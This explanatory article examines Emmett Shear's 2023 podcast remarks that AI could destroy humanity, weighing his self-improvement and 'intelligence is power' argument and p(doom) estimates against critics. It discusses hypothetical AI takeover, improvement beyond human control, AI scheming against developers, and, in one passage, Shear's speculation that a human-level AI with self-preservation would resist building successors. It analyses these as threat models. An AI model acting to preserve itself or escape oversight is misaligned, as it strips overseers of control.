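# Emmett Shear's 2023 podcast remarks on the existential risk of AI

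## Who was Emmett Shear in 2023, and where did he speak about AI risk?

Emmett Shear is an American internet entrepreneur who co-founded Twitch, a website where people broadcast live video, often of themselves playing games. He ran the company until March 2023. Later that year, he said on two podcasts that artificial intelligence might destroy humanity. Clips of these earlier interviews circulated widely in November, when the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, appointed him interim chief executive.

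### Kiko, Justin.tv and Twitch

Shear studied computer science at Yale. In 2005 he joined the first group of start-ups at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that gives very young companies money and advice in return for a stake. There he and his childhood friend Justin Kan built Kiko, an online calendar. After Google released its own calendar, the two sold Kiko on eBay for about $250,000. Zahn (2023), in *What to know about new OpenAI interim CEO Emmett Shear*, a profile for ABC News, quotes Shear as later calling Kiko "a story in repeated mistakes and failure".

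In 2007, Shear, Kan, Michael Seibel and Kyle Vogt started Justin.tv to broadcast Kan's life around the clock from a camera on his head. Within months they let other people open channels. Gaming outgrew everything else on the site, so in 2011 the founders launched a separate site for it, Twitch, and Shear became its chief executive that August. Within two years of its launch, Twitch drew 45 million unique visitors in a single month, and in 2014 Amazon bought it for about $1 billion. Shear stayed on until early 2023 (Fortune, 2025). He announced his resignation on 16 March and handed the job to Twitch's president, Dan Clancy. Gizmodo reported that he kept an advisory role.

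He also became a part-time partner at Y Combinator in 2011, advising the founders in each new group. Graham's *Welcome Kevin, Michael, Steve, Dalton, and Andrew* lists him as one of eight part-time partners, alongside Sam Altman, who went on to run OpenAI. On 11 May 2023, five weeks before the first of the two interviews, Y Combinator welcomed Shear back as a visiting group partner.

Shear knew software and some of the people building AI, but he was not an AI researcher and had never run an AI company. (Softmax, the AI start-up he co-founded, dates from March 2025.) His remarks therefore carry no special technical authority and have to be judged on their reasoning. Critics of AI companies often say that warnings of catastrophe also advertise the product, but Shear had no AI product to advertise in the summer of 2023. If anything, as an investor and adviser to start-ups, he had reasons to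 want the technology to move quickly.

### The argument he walked into

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Millions of people could now try a system that wrote essays and code on request, and a small research community's old worry about AI risk became a public argument. An open letter that spring called for a pause on the largest AI experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a one-sentence call to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

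The statement's signatories mattered more than its wording. Hundreds of people signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to an accompanying text, people still found it hard to speak up about the most extreme risks, and the statement was meant to make this easier.

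Some critics quickly pointed out that signatories were still funding the research they warned about, and that AI companies benefit when the public overestimates how powerful their systems are. Others, including Human Rights Watch, wanted scientists to work on known harms instead of speculative future ones. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called this a false choice because a society can manage several risks at once.

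All this was about two weeks old when Shear's first interview appeared. His view was alarming, but by June 2023 it was no longer unusual, and other podcasts were covering the same subject. On 15 June, Clearer Thinking interviewed Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, in *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023). A week later, the same show interviewed Connor Leahy, who leads an AI safety company, in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023).

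Shear's first host was Logan Bartlett, who invests in software companies for the venture capital firm Redpoint Ventures. His podcast, The Logan Bartlett Show, is normally about how founders build businesses, but two long episodes that spring were on other subjects. One was *Robin Hanson (economist)* (2023), released on 7 April, whose full title includes the question of whether AI is not going to kill us all after all. Hanson is a well-known sceptic of sudden AI catastrophe, and the episode's chapters include one on pausing AI development and another on how fast a take-off might be.

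A month later, on 6 May, the guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone. Upcarta's *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Says It's Too Late to Save Humanity* (2023), a directory entry for the episode, gives its length as 198 minutes. In the notes to The Logan Bartlett Show's *Eliezer Yudkowsky (AI Safety Expert) Explains How AI Could Destroy Humanity*, Bartlett said he hoped to "bridge the divide" between people who think humanity is heading off a cliff and people who think AI is "not a big deal". The last chapter of the conversation covers the role of venture capitalists, and Bartlett is one himself. Six episodes later, he interviewed a guest from the start-up world who shared some of Yudkowsky's fear.

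### The vocabulary

The argument has its own terms, and Shear's remarks are hard to follow without them.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. In 2023, GPT-4 could write an essay or a short program, but it could not do an office job unsupervised for a month. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chess programs have had that kind of lead in chess for decades, and a superintelligence would also have it in science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.

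Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and the improved AI does so again, is the supposed route from AGI to superintelligence. Designing AI is itself intellectual work, so a system that can do all intellectual work can do that too. How quickly the process runs depends on whether each round is easier or harder than the one before. Suppose the first round takes a year and every later round takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds two, however many rounds there are. If instead each improvement is harder to find than the last, or has to wait for new chips and slow experiments, the rounds stop getting shorter and progress looks much more ordinary. People in the field call the first case a fast take-off, and much of the long disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is about how likely it is.

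Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour fit what people want or value. This is hard, partly because people struggle to state fully what they want, and partly because a system can behave well in every test without having the aims its makers intended.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A war that killed a billion people would therefore not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

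P(doom), pronounced "p doom", is a person's subjective probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It has no standard definition, so different people's figures are hard to compare. People differ on whether to count only extinction or also any permanent loss of human control, whether to consider only this century or all future time, and whether to assume that somebody will build AGI or factor in the chance that nobody does. On the day of the Hanson episode, the entrepreneur Liron Shapira put his own figure at 45 percent and Hanson's at under 1 percent. Shear's answer, a range from 5 to 50 percent, includes most of the values between those two.

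A doomer is someone who thinks advanced AI may well be catastrophic. The term is often derogatory, though Shear applied it to himself. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology, including AI, developed as fast as possible.

### The two interviews

The first interview, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Emmett Shear (Co-Founder, Twitch)* (2023), appeared on 16 June 2023 as episode 69 and runs for 2 hours, 23 minutes and 7 seconds. Most of it is about business, with chapters on Justin.tv, Twitch's early growth, looking after streamers, management lessons and a debate about remote work. The episode's title mentions stories from Twitch but not AI. The show notes list what Shear is "most scared about" in AI last.

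The chapter "AI Concerns" begins at 1:44:45, nearly three quarters of the way through the episode, and lasts just under 19 minutes. "Being a techno optimist" follows at 2:03:28 and lasts another 14 minutes. A listener who stops after the first chapter hears Shear's fear but misses the discussion of his general faith in technology. Even if both chapters count as talk about AI, they fill less than a quarter of the episode.

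The second interview, My First Million's *Emmett Shear* (2023), is episode 494 of a podcast about business ideas and the people who have them, released on 11 September. Shaan Puri, who hosted this episode, had worked with Shear and knew him well. On the day Shear resigned from Twitch, Puri released My First Million's *Twitch CEO Resigns After 16 Years* (2023), a solo episode on nine things he had learned from working with him. AI is again one subject among many in the interview. Shear also talks about solving problems, understanding customers and the start-up ideas he likes. The AI chapter runs from 41:00 to 56:50, after which Puri turns to whether Twitch's success was luck or skill. This time the producers advertised the subject, ending the episode's title with "AI Doomsday Odds" and naming the chapter "Is AI going to kill us all?"

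Together the two chapters on AI risk run about 35 minutes. No other long interview from before 19 November 2023 is known to contain substantial remarks by Shear on the subject. *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?* (Henshall, 2023) gives that as the date of his appointment. Two later conversations are easy to confuse with the earlier pair. The Social Radars' *Emmett Shear, Co-Founder of Twitch* (2023) came out on 22 November, during the OpenAI affair, but its notes describe a history of Twitch. Clearer Thinking's *Worldviews, altruism, and embracing variance (with Emmett Shear)* (2024) covers the different types of AI risk and has a published transcript, but it dates from June 2024, so it is poor evidence for what he said a year earlier.

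### How good is the record?

The audio is the only complete record of both interviews, so it settles any dispute about wording. Neither show's own episode page has a transcript. The podcast app Metacast advertises one to its users in its listing of The Logan Bartlett Show, but app transcripts are usually machine-generated and need checking against the audio.

The show notes are reliable for dates, hosts and the order of topics. They are a poor guide to Shear's opinions because the producers wrote the titles. "Doomsday odds," for example, is the podcast's phrase, not his. The notes for The Logan Bartlett Show also give his tenure as chief executive as 16 years, but he had held the post for less than 12. The 16 years run from October 2006, when he and his friends began work on live video.

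The press quoted the Bartlett interview heavily, and somewhat hastily, in November 2023, and reports gave different dates for it. BGR correctly put it in June, and Zahn in July. Tech Newsday's *Twitch Co-Founder Emmett Shear Appointed as Interim CEO of OpenAI* (2023) placed it "four months ago", while NDTV's *Emmett Shear, Interim CEO Of OpenAI, Once Referred To AI As "Dangerous"* gave only "recently". Zahn also wrongly dated Shear's departure from Twitch to 2022. These small errors don't cast much doubt on the quotations, which reporters could copy straight from the recording.

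Missing context is a bigger problem than wrong dates. In Zahn's report, Shear calls AI "pretty inherently dangerous". Tech Newsday quotes him as saying that "that kind of intelligence is intrinsically a dangerous thing". Both quotations may well be exact, but they leave different impressions because the second is about one kind of intelligence and leaves out the sentence that would identify it. NDTV's headline includes the word "dangerous", but its article quotes him as saying that "upsides usually outweigh downsides". A press quotation is decent evidence that Shear used certain words, but much weaker evidence of what he was applying them to. Paraphrase is weaker still, because it depends on the reporter's interpretation of what he meant.

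## Why did he think AI could destroy humanity?

Shear's argument is short, and press reports of the Bartlett interview include most of it. He viewed technology favourably, with AI as the one exception.

### The argument

1. Technology usually does more good than harm. NDTV quotes him as telling Bartlett that "upsides usually outweigh downsides, and every technology can be misused".
2. For now, AI needs people to improve it. This is NDTV's paraphrase.
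3. As AI gets better at solving problems in general, it will come to solve the ones involved in building AI. In his words, these are "all of the things you would need to design artificial intelligence".
4. AI can then improve itself, quickly and without help, until people can no longer control it. NDTV reports the speed and BGR's *OpenAI's new CEO Emmett Shear* (2023) the loss of control, both in paraphrase.
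5. "Intelligence is power." BGR quotes him as adding that humans dominate the planet "pretty much entirely because we're smarter than the other creatures now".
6. An AI much smarter than people, with aims that conflict with theirs, could therefore overpower humanity. NDTV gives the conclusion in paraphrase. The clause about aims appears in none of these reports, so it counts as an unstated premise.

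Shear begins by conceding a common objection to worries about AI, that earlier generations also feared new technologies and were mostly wrong. In August 2023 he wrote on X, in a post that Vice quotes, that he was "basically e/acc on literally everything except" the attempt to build human-level AI. He called AGI "a pit trap with spikes" on the way to progress. He argues that AGI differs from other inventions because it could improve itself.

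Tech Newsday quoted Shear as calling "that kind of intelligence" dangerous. In BGR's fuller account, the phrase comes right after his description of AI that designs better AI. He was talking about a future system that could do this, whereas the chatbots of 2023 still depended on people for every improvement.

BGR and NDTV both take these remarks from Bartlett's show. The notes to My First Million's *Life After Twitch, Jeff Bezos Lessons & AI Doomsday Odds* (2023) list a chapter on whether AI will kill everyone but do not include Shear's answer, and none of the six steps depends on that answer. Cirstea (2023) linked to the AI chapters of both interviews on the forum LessWrong the day after Shear's appointment. Cirstea found Shear's views "surprisingly nuanced" and mentioned no difference between the two interviews.

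### Why would its aims differ from ours?

A system that could overpower humanity might not want to. Shear told Bartlett that he accepted Yudkowsky's chain of reasoning, according to AIPressRoom's *OpenAI's New CEO Said Something Terrifying a Few Months Ago*, a repost of a Futurism article. Yudkowsky's explanation of why such a system might turn on humanity is therefore the natural one to assume Shear had in mind. Shear gave that explanation himself after his time at OpenAI, in *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, Segan's interview with him for the financial technology company Mercury. He cited the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence does not determine what it wants. He said the worry was whether a very smart AI "intrinsically and automatically cares about cooperating with us".

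The thesis shows only that a brilliant system could have aims people would hate. The usual argument for expecting such aims is based on how developers make modern AI. They choose a way to score a system's outputs, then adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well. They don't write in the aims directly, so the system ends up with whatever aims happened to produce good scores. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, describes modern AI as "grown" and the products of ordinary engineering as "crafted". It also compares training to evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced a species that invented contraception.

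An AI whose aims differ from ours could harm us without being hostile. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses the example of ants on a building site. The builders have nothing against the ants, but they want the land for something else and have the bulldozers to clear it. The article concludes that a superintelligence whose goals were "even slightly misaligned" with ours could cause human extinction in the same way. But builders and ants have almost no aims in common, so the example is weak evidence about a system that shares most of our aims and gets a few wrong.

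By the end of 2023, Shear had his own doubts about this. In *If AI were up to Emmett Shear*, the second part of the same conversation, published by Mercury on 19 December, he said that the "optimizers" built so far are people and organisations, and that nobody can point those at arbitrary goals. He also gave a more hopeful version of the comparison with animals. He argued that people hunted the dodo to extinction because they were barely smart enough to cooperate, and that they now try to save the whales. He imagined that something much smarter than us could also learn to live peacefully with us.

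Shear's argument is much weaker if greater intelligence tends to bring greater care for others, but human history offers little support for that hope. People protect whales, but they also raise and kill billions of chickens a year, more efficiently than their less knowledgeable ancestors could. Nobody can yet examine the aims of a superintelligence, and the aims of weaker systems may be a bad guide to them. Shear's conclusion depends on the premise that a superintelligence's aims would conflict with ours, which remains conjecture.

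### The "universe-destroying bomb"

Shear's most quoted comparison is that AI is "like a universe-destroying bomb". NDTV says he made it in the Bartlett interview. The Mary Sue's *OpenAI Has a New Interim CEO, and He Has an Interesting Stance* credits Business Insider and mentions only "former interviews", while South China Morning Post's *OpenAI's new 'super opinionated' CEO Emmett Shear*, a Bloomberg report, doesn't say where he made it. NDTV is probably right, since The Mary Sue runs the phrase together with the "intelligence is power" remarks that BGR also traces to Bartlett's show. But NDTV's report is not careful enough to settle the point alone, since it gives the bottom of Shear's probability range as 2 percent where other outlets give 5.

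In the next sentence NDTV quotes, Shear says the danger is "bad in a way that makes global warming not a problem". He was comparing severity, because climate change would leave survivors and the catastrophe he had in mind would not. The comparison doesn't imply that either is more likely, or that people should ignore climate change.

The reports do not include his reason for ranking AI above every other dangerous technology, but his remarks to Mercury suggest one. He described himself as an engineer and said engineers make things work by building a small one first and then a bigger one. They learn from each failure. He thought this method would run into trouble near superintelligence, because the system's behavior would change in ways that are "very unpredictable and a little terrifying". Aviation became safe through a long series of crashes that people could investigate, but a failure that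 destroyed everything would leave nobody to investigate it.

A second difference follows from his claim that intelligence is power. Unlike a nuclear weapon or a pollutant, an AI with conflicting aims might work out what its opponents will try next and plan around the usual defences.

The word "universe" is stranger, since human extinction would leave the rest of the universe intact. Shear told Segan that people fear AI will turn everyone into "carbon dust" for its own construction projects. A system that needed matter for building would have no obvious reason to stop at the Earth. This extrapolates from an already speculative premise, and the case for worrying about human extinction does not depend on it.

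### Can AI improve itself beyond control?

Shear told Segan that people are smart enough to build a human-level AI and to improve it, so a human-level AI should be smart enough "by definition" to improve itself.

Thousands of researchers build AI, using expensive data centres and decades of published work, so a single AI as capable as one researcher would add only one to their number. But software can be copied, Shear said in the Mercury interview, and a company with a human-level AI could put "a hundred thousand trained researchers in parallel" on the problem of improving it. He therefore expected the first company with such an AI to be very hard to catch, unless a close rival had a fundamentally better approach.

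He also knew the objection that each gain in intelligence might be harder to get than the last. Using IQ as a rough stand-in, he said some people believe that going from 100 to 300 is exponentially harder than going from 50 to 100. He replied that "we have no idea", because nobody has tried. That is a fair answer, but it only leaves open the possibility of runaway improvement, without giving a reason to expect it.

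Robin Hanson, the economist who appeared on The Logan Bartlett Show two months before Shear, has a more developed objection, which he set out in his 2014 blog post *I Still Don't Get Foom*. "Foom" is a nickname for a sudden explosion of machine intelligence. Hanson accepts that machines will eventually beat people at nearly every mental task, and he thinks the world economy could one day grow far faster than it does now. But he doubts that there will be a *local* explosion, in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than a person to being able to take over the world.

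His main reason is that innovation usually comes in many small pieces. Thousands of teams find them, and the teams copy each other, trade and hire each other's staff, so a lead in one place soon leaks out. "Intelligence", on this view, is a name for average performance over a great many tasks, and most of those tasks need their own tools and knowledge. There may be no master trick that improves everything at once. Hanson also appeals to history. Farming and then industry each made the human economy grow many times faster, yet neither allowed a single village or factory to overtake everybody else. (Industrial countries did conquer much of the world, which is not very reassuring for whoever is in the slower group.)

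The dispute depends on how quickly a project could gain on the rest of the world and whether rivals could copy its advances. A project that begins with a thousandth of the combined capability of the rest of the world has to double about ten times relative to everyone else to draw level, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Governments and rivals would have a decade to react if each doubling took a year, but only ten weeks if each took a week. If rivals copied every advance as it came, the project would never draw level.

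Yudkowsky replies that AI research differs from other kinds of innovation because its product can do the research. He also points to human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, but the practical results were far greater than that increase would suggest, which is hard to reconcile with steeply diminishing returns to intelligence. In 2017 he added the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program with a fairly simple design that taught itself the board game Go without using human games. Within three days it surpassed the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that humans pulled ahead of other apes mainly because they became able to share what they learned.

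When Shear spoke, people still did nearly all AI research, so neither side had much direct evidence. In the Mercury interviews he said language models were mostly matching patterns, and he doubted that making them bigger would be enough. AI companies now use such models to write much of their code. Writing code is only part of designing AI, and people still direct the work, but this is a real step towards what he predicted.

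There is much less evidence for improvement *beyond control*. If a company's pace of progress doubled, that could be the start of a fast take-off or a one-time gain from adopting a very good tool, after which progress would continue at a new, steady speed. A second doubling in much less time than the first would help distinguish these. Control also depends on more than speed, since researchers can lose track of a system that improves slowly and can stop a fast one if they notice in time and are willing to.

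### Is intelligence power?

Shear's comparison with other animals is appealing because chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends largely on what people decide. He made a similar comparison in Mercury's interview, saying that apes would have no idea if asked what the world would look like once humans were much smarter than them.

Scholars dispute whether smartness explains the difference. The philosopher Rachel Powell said on the podcast Mindscape that she does not think humans are smarter than dolphins. She credited the human advantage to "cumulative culture", the knowledge that each generation inherits, adds to and passes on. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known defender of this explanation, and his 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled *Why Humans Survived and Smarter Species Didn't*. In his book *The Secret of Our Success*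 (2015), he describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers had the same brains as the locals but lacked the inherited knowledge of which plants to eat and how to remove the poison from them.

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann et al., 2007), which Henrich draws on, compared two-and-a-half-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. This suggests that the ability to learn from one another came first and that much of the rest of human intelligence built on it. Because the children were toddlers, the result does not show that people in general reason only as well as chimpanzees.

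The timing is further evidence that humans don't dominate the planet "pretty much entirely because we're smarter." Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, so people with brains much like ours lived as foragers for some 96 percent of that time. If intelligence alone were enough, we would expect that dominance to have come much sooner.

Power among people is also only loosely related to intelligence. Presidents and generals are seldom the cleverest people in their countries. They have power because institutions give it to them and other people follow their orders. A genius in prison has very little power, and an AI that relies on other people to run its computers and pay for its electricity might seem to be in a similar position.

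AI benefits from culture too. A language model starts with much of humanity's written knowledge, which no early human had, and copies of one system can share what they learn far faster than a teacher can pass it to a pupil. Shear's hundred thousand researchers would resemble a society more than a lone genius, so if Henrich's cultural explanation is right, there is still reason for concern, though a different one.

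As for physical access, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued on Clearer Thinking that it is "pretty easy to convert information into actions in the world". A system that could only send text might still predict the stock market or solve scientific problems, and someone would pay for the results. It could then use the money to hire people and rent more computers. His host, Spencer Greenberg, raised the possibility of a buffer, such as only letting the AI print text on a screen, but wondered how much it could achieve even then. In practice, companies have mostly connected AI agents to email, code and the internet, because an agent without access is of little use to customers.

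This reply shows that an AI could acquire resources, and that people have commercial reasons to hand some over, but not that it could acquire enough to defeat every government, especially before anyone noticed. Laboratory work, manufacturing and construction take time however clever the planner is. There is good support for the claim that intelligence brings some power, but it is still conjecture that enough intelligence would overcome all human resistance.

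The comparison with animals also leaves out an advantage humans have. People can design AI, test it and restrict what it can access while it is still weaker than they are, whereas apes could do none of this with humans.

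## How likely did he think catastrophe was, and what did he want done?

In June 2023 Shear put the probability of doom between 5 and 50 percent. AIPressRoom has the fullest printed account of the exchange. Shear told Bartlett that Yudkowsky thinks "we're all doomed for sure", and that he accepted Yudkowsky's argument but did not share his certainty. Bartlett then said that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, put the figure at about 25 to 50 percent, and that most AI researchers seem to give "some percentage". Shear answered, in cruder terms, that this should cause you to panic.

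That answer was about other people's estimates, which Bartlett had described fairly. In March 2023, SSC Podcast (2023), an audio edition of the blog Astral Codex Ten, listed several estimates. The median machine learning researcher in a survey by Katja Grace said 5 to 10 percent, and the average person working on alignment said about 30 percent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said 2 percent, the philosopher Will MacAskill said 3 percent, and Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90 percent. Shear's range starts near the median researcher's estimate and ends far below Yudkowsky's.

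According to BGR, he also shared part of the interview on X and wrote that it "more or less captures my high level beliefs" about AI and its dangers.

### Why was he less certain than Yudkowsky?

Someone can accept the logic of an argument and still doubt its conclusion. Suppose the conclusion requires all five steps of an argument to hold. Someone who is 98 percent sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be about 90 percent sure of the conclusion. At 87 percent per step, that falls to about 50 percent, and at 55 percent per step, to about 5 percent. Shear could therefore agree with Yudkowsky that every step is more likely than not and still assign catastrophe a much lower probability than Yudkowsky does.

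Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of multiplication. He argues that people underestimate how likely the later steps become once the earlier ones have happened, and that they forget other routes to the same outcome. Both mistakes would make the estimate too low.

Shear explained his own doubts most fully to Mercury in December 2023, six months after the Bartlett interview. He called Yudkowsky "fundamentally a philosopher and a mathematician" who looks for a closed-form solution, meaning an exact answer worked out in advance. Shear saw alignment as an engineering problem. He said that the builders of the world's longest bridge have never built one that long, but they know principles from shorter bridges that will hopefully still apply. He hoped researchers would likewise learn general lessons about how intelligences work by working on systems close to human level.

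Shear and Yudkowsky disagree about whether those lessons would carry over to a superintelligence, whose behaviour even Shear expected to change unpredictably. If the change is large enough, experience with weaker systems could give researchers false confidence. Shear's account of Yudkowsky's training may explain why Yudkowsky wants an exact answer, but it isn't evidence that we can do without one.

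In the other half of the Mercury conversation, Shear told Segan that Yudkowsky thought human-level AI was fairly close, but that he himself thought it was "substantially farther away". His 90 percent interval for general AI was 4 to 40 years, or roughly 2027 to 2063. A later date makes superintelligence safer only if people use the extra years to learn how to build it safely.

Shear's most unusual reason for hope was that a human-level AI might itself oppose building a smarter one. He told Mercury that such a system, if it had any sense of self-preservation, should worry that a superintelligent successor would wipe it out too, and so should side with the people who want to stop. This is in tension with his prediction that human-level AI would quickly improve itself, since self-improvement might stall if the system fears its successors. But the system might also see a smarter version as a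 continuation of itself, or have no wish to survive at all, and a company in a race could train it to do the work anyway.

### What were Christiano's figures?

BGR reports that Shear was reacting to a figure of 22 percent from Christiano, while AIPressRoom reports that Bartlett quoted 25 to 50 percent. Christiano had given several numbers that spring, and they measured different things.

In late April 2023 he appeared on Bankless, a technology podcast. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying there might be "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, he said in the same interview that there was "something like a 10-20% chance of AI takeover", ending with many or most humans dead. He also published a more careful breakdown that month, which the LessWrong post *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom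 Model* reproduces. "Powerful AI" there means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from AI that humans build; 7% from smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover; 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism |
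| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover; 9% from the other deaths above; 15% from other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

The outcomes overlap, so adding the three totals would count some futures twice. Only about half of the takeover risk involves most people dying within the ten years, and a third of the 46 percent involves neither a takeover nor mass death. Christiano's "50-50" on the podcast is close to the 46 percent in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, so he probably used "doom" to mean the ruin of humanity's future in this broad sense.

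Bartlett's "25 to 50" doesn't exactly match any of these figures. He may have rounded 22 and 46, which would make two estimates of different events sound like an uncertain estimate of one event.

A related problem is that BGR's report invites readers to imagine a 22 percent chance of dying today. Christiano's 22 percent was for an AI takeover, which many people might survive. His nearest figure for dying was 20 percent, within ten years of somebody building powerful AI. These differences matter a good deal when comparing Christiano's estimates with Shear's, because Shear didn't define doom for Bartlett in the published quotations. They have less bearing on Shear's reaction, since even Christiano's lowest figure is a one-in-ten chance of an AI takeover.

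### What does a range from 5 to 50 percent mean?

Shear put the chance of catastrophe between one in twenty and one in two. That is a wide range, but it excludes both the view that catastrophe is practically impossible and the view that it is practically certain.

Shear deliberately gave a range, 5 to 50 percent. He told Mercury that he does not believe in "point estimates for probabilities" and compared a belief to a commodity on an exchange, which has one price at which dealers will buy and a higher price at which they will sell. If a ticket paid a dollar in the event that AI destroyed humanity, then on that range he would buy it for less than 5 cents, sell it for more than 50, and decline to trade at any price in between.

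Shear's range of 5 to 50 percent does not give a single best estimate. The midpoint is 27.5 percent, but the geometric mean is about 16 percent, roughly three times the bottom of the range and a third of the top. *P(Doom)*, a play-money forecasting market on the next figure Shear states, does not accept ranges wider than 15 points as an answer.

The case for caution also depends on why his range was so wide. When Mercury asked him in December about the risk from self-improving AI, he said it "depends a lot on how we get there". If he meant the same in June, 5 percent might describe a careful path and 50 percent a reckless one, and choosing the careful path would avoid most of the danger. But the range might instead reflect ignorance of some fact about intelligence that no policy can change, in which case it would give much less reason to think that caution would help.

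He could treat both ends of the range as grounds for action. If a disaster would kill 20,000 people, the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is 1,000 at a probability of 5 percent and 10,000 at 50 percent. A measure that prevented the disaster but killed 500 people would be worth taking in either case, while one that killed 5,000 would be worth taking at 50 percent but not at 5. So a person can be very unsure of the probability and still know that modest precautions make sense, but the uncertainty matters again once the precautions themselves do a lot of harm.

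With all 8 billion people at risk, the expected loss is 400 million deaths at the bottom of Shear's range. Almost any precaution that works seems worthwhile by comparison. The weakness of this calculation is that a big enough loss will justify nearly anything, even if the probability is made up.

There is no agreed way to estimate the probability. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count. The outcome won't settle the question either, since humanity could come through safely whether the risk was 5 percent or 50 percent. Shear made a similar point to Mercury about forecasts of when general AI will arrive. He said anyone can almost certainly be right by giving a range of one day to 10,000 years, and the hard part is narrowing it.

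A commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* dislikes the term because it is ambiguous, but argues that people who work on preventing an AI takeover still need a rough estimate of how likely one is. They can make the estimate more useful by asking how large the risk would be under specific conditions, such as if an AI were scheming (secretly working against its developers) or if a responsible company had a three-year lead over its rivals.

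This is a good argument for using numbers to compare plans, but a weaker one for relying on a single figure given on a podcast without a definition or conditions. Shear's range is best read as meaning that he took catastrophe seriously but was not confident it would happen. The exact numbers at either end deserve little weight beyond that.

### What did he want done?

In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. Shear proposed something milder on X. The accounts of his Bartlett interview in BGR and AIPressRoom cover the danger but mention no remedy.

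In September 2023 Shear wrote on X that he favoured slowing AI development down rather than pausing it. If the current speed was 10, he wrote, a pause would mean 0, and he would aim for 1 or 2. Progress that would take one year at the current speed would take five years at 2 and ten at 1. He did not say there whether "speed" meant computing power, spending or the abilities of the systems, and a regulator would have to choose one before enforcing a slowdown.

 

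The proposal fits with what he had said on X in August, that he was enthusiastic about nearly every technology except human-level AI. Although he wanted to slow the field, he also worked in it. He told Mercury that he had been consulting for Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, before he took the job at OpenAI.

Whether slowing AI would reduce the risk depends on how much alignment research slows with it. If AI advances at a fifth of its former pace while alignment research continues at full speed, researchers get five times as long to prepare for each new level of ability. But Shear expected the most important lessons to come from experiments on systems near human level. Nobody can run those experiments until the systems exist, so slowing down years beforehand might only postpone the experiments.

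Waiting also carries a risk. Shear told Mercury that people would never give up computers, and that with enough laptops somebody would eventually find self-improving AI on one of them. He thought it was good that the work still needed giant research organisations, because other people could check it. He offered this as a reason not to abandon the technology, but it is also a reason against a long slowdown, since computers would keep getting cheaper. Slowing down would also delay whatever good AI can do, in medicine for example, and a company that slowed down alone might lose its place to a less careful one.

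### Did he keep these views?

By December 2023 he had changed his mind about the timing. He told Mercury that he was "not that into slowing down right now", because human-level AI was not close enough, and that the pause should come when it was. He also put the chance that self-improving AI would be locked into misalignment once it passed a certain threshold at 1 to 50 percent. Bartlett had asked a different question, but if misaligned self-improving AI is the main way that AI could destroy humanity, the risk by that route cannot exceed the chance of misalignment. His lower limit had therefore probably fallen from 5 percent to 1 or less, while the upper limit stayed at 50. In June 2024 he gave Clearer Thinking a more detailed proposal. Governments should respond to harms from AI as an ordinary tool only after they occurred. Projects that might lead to self-improvement should have to register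 and be tested for how close they were to it. Near the threshold, the answer was probably to "slow down or stop", unless there was a very good reason to think that people understood what would happen next. He thought that point was still "quite far" away.

In 2025, as head of Softmax, Shear sounded closer to Yudkowsky about the danger but further from him about the solution. He endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and Doom Debates' *Ex-OpenAI CEO Says AI Labs Are Making a HUGE Mistake* (2025) quotes him as calling the current path "extremely dangerous". In a November interview transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he said that if people build a superhuman tool and try to steer it, "everyone will die". He argued that such a tool would be dangerous even if it obeyed, because its owners would have far more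 power than wisdom. The only good outcome, he said, was an AI that "actually cares about us" and would refuse a terrible order. Softmax hoped to create one by training many AI agents together in simulations where they have to cooperate and compete. According to Shear, Yudkowsky considered this hopeless, and Shear admitted that Yudkowsky "could be right".

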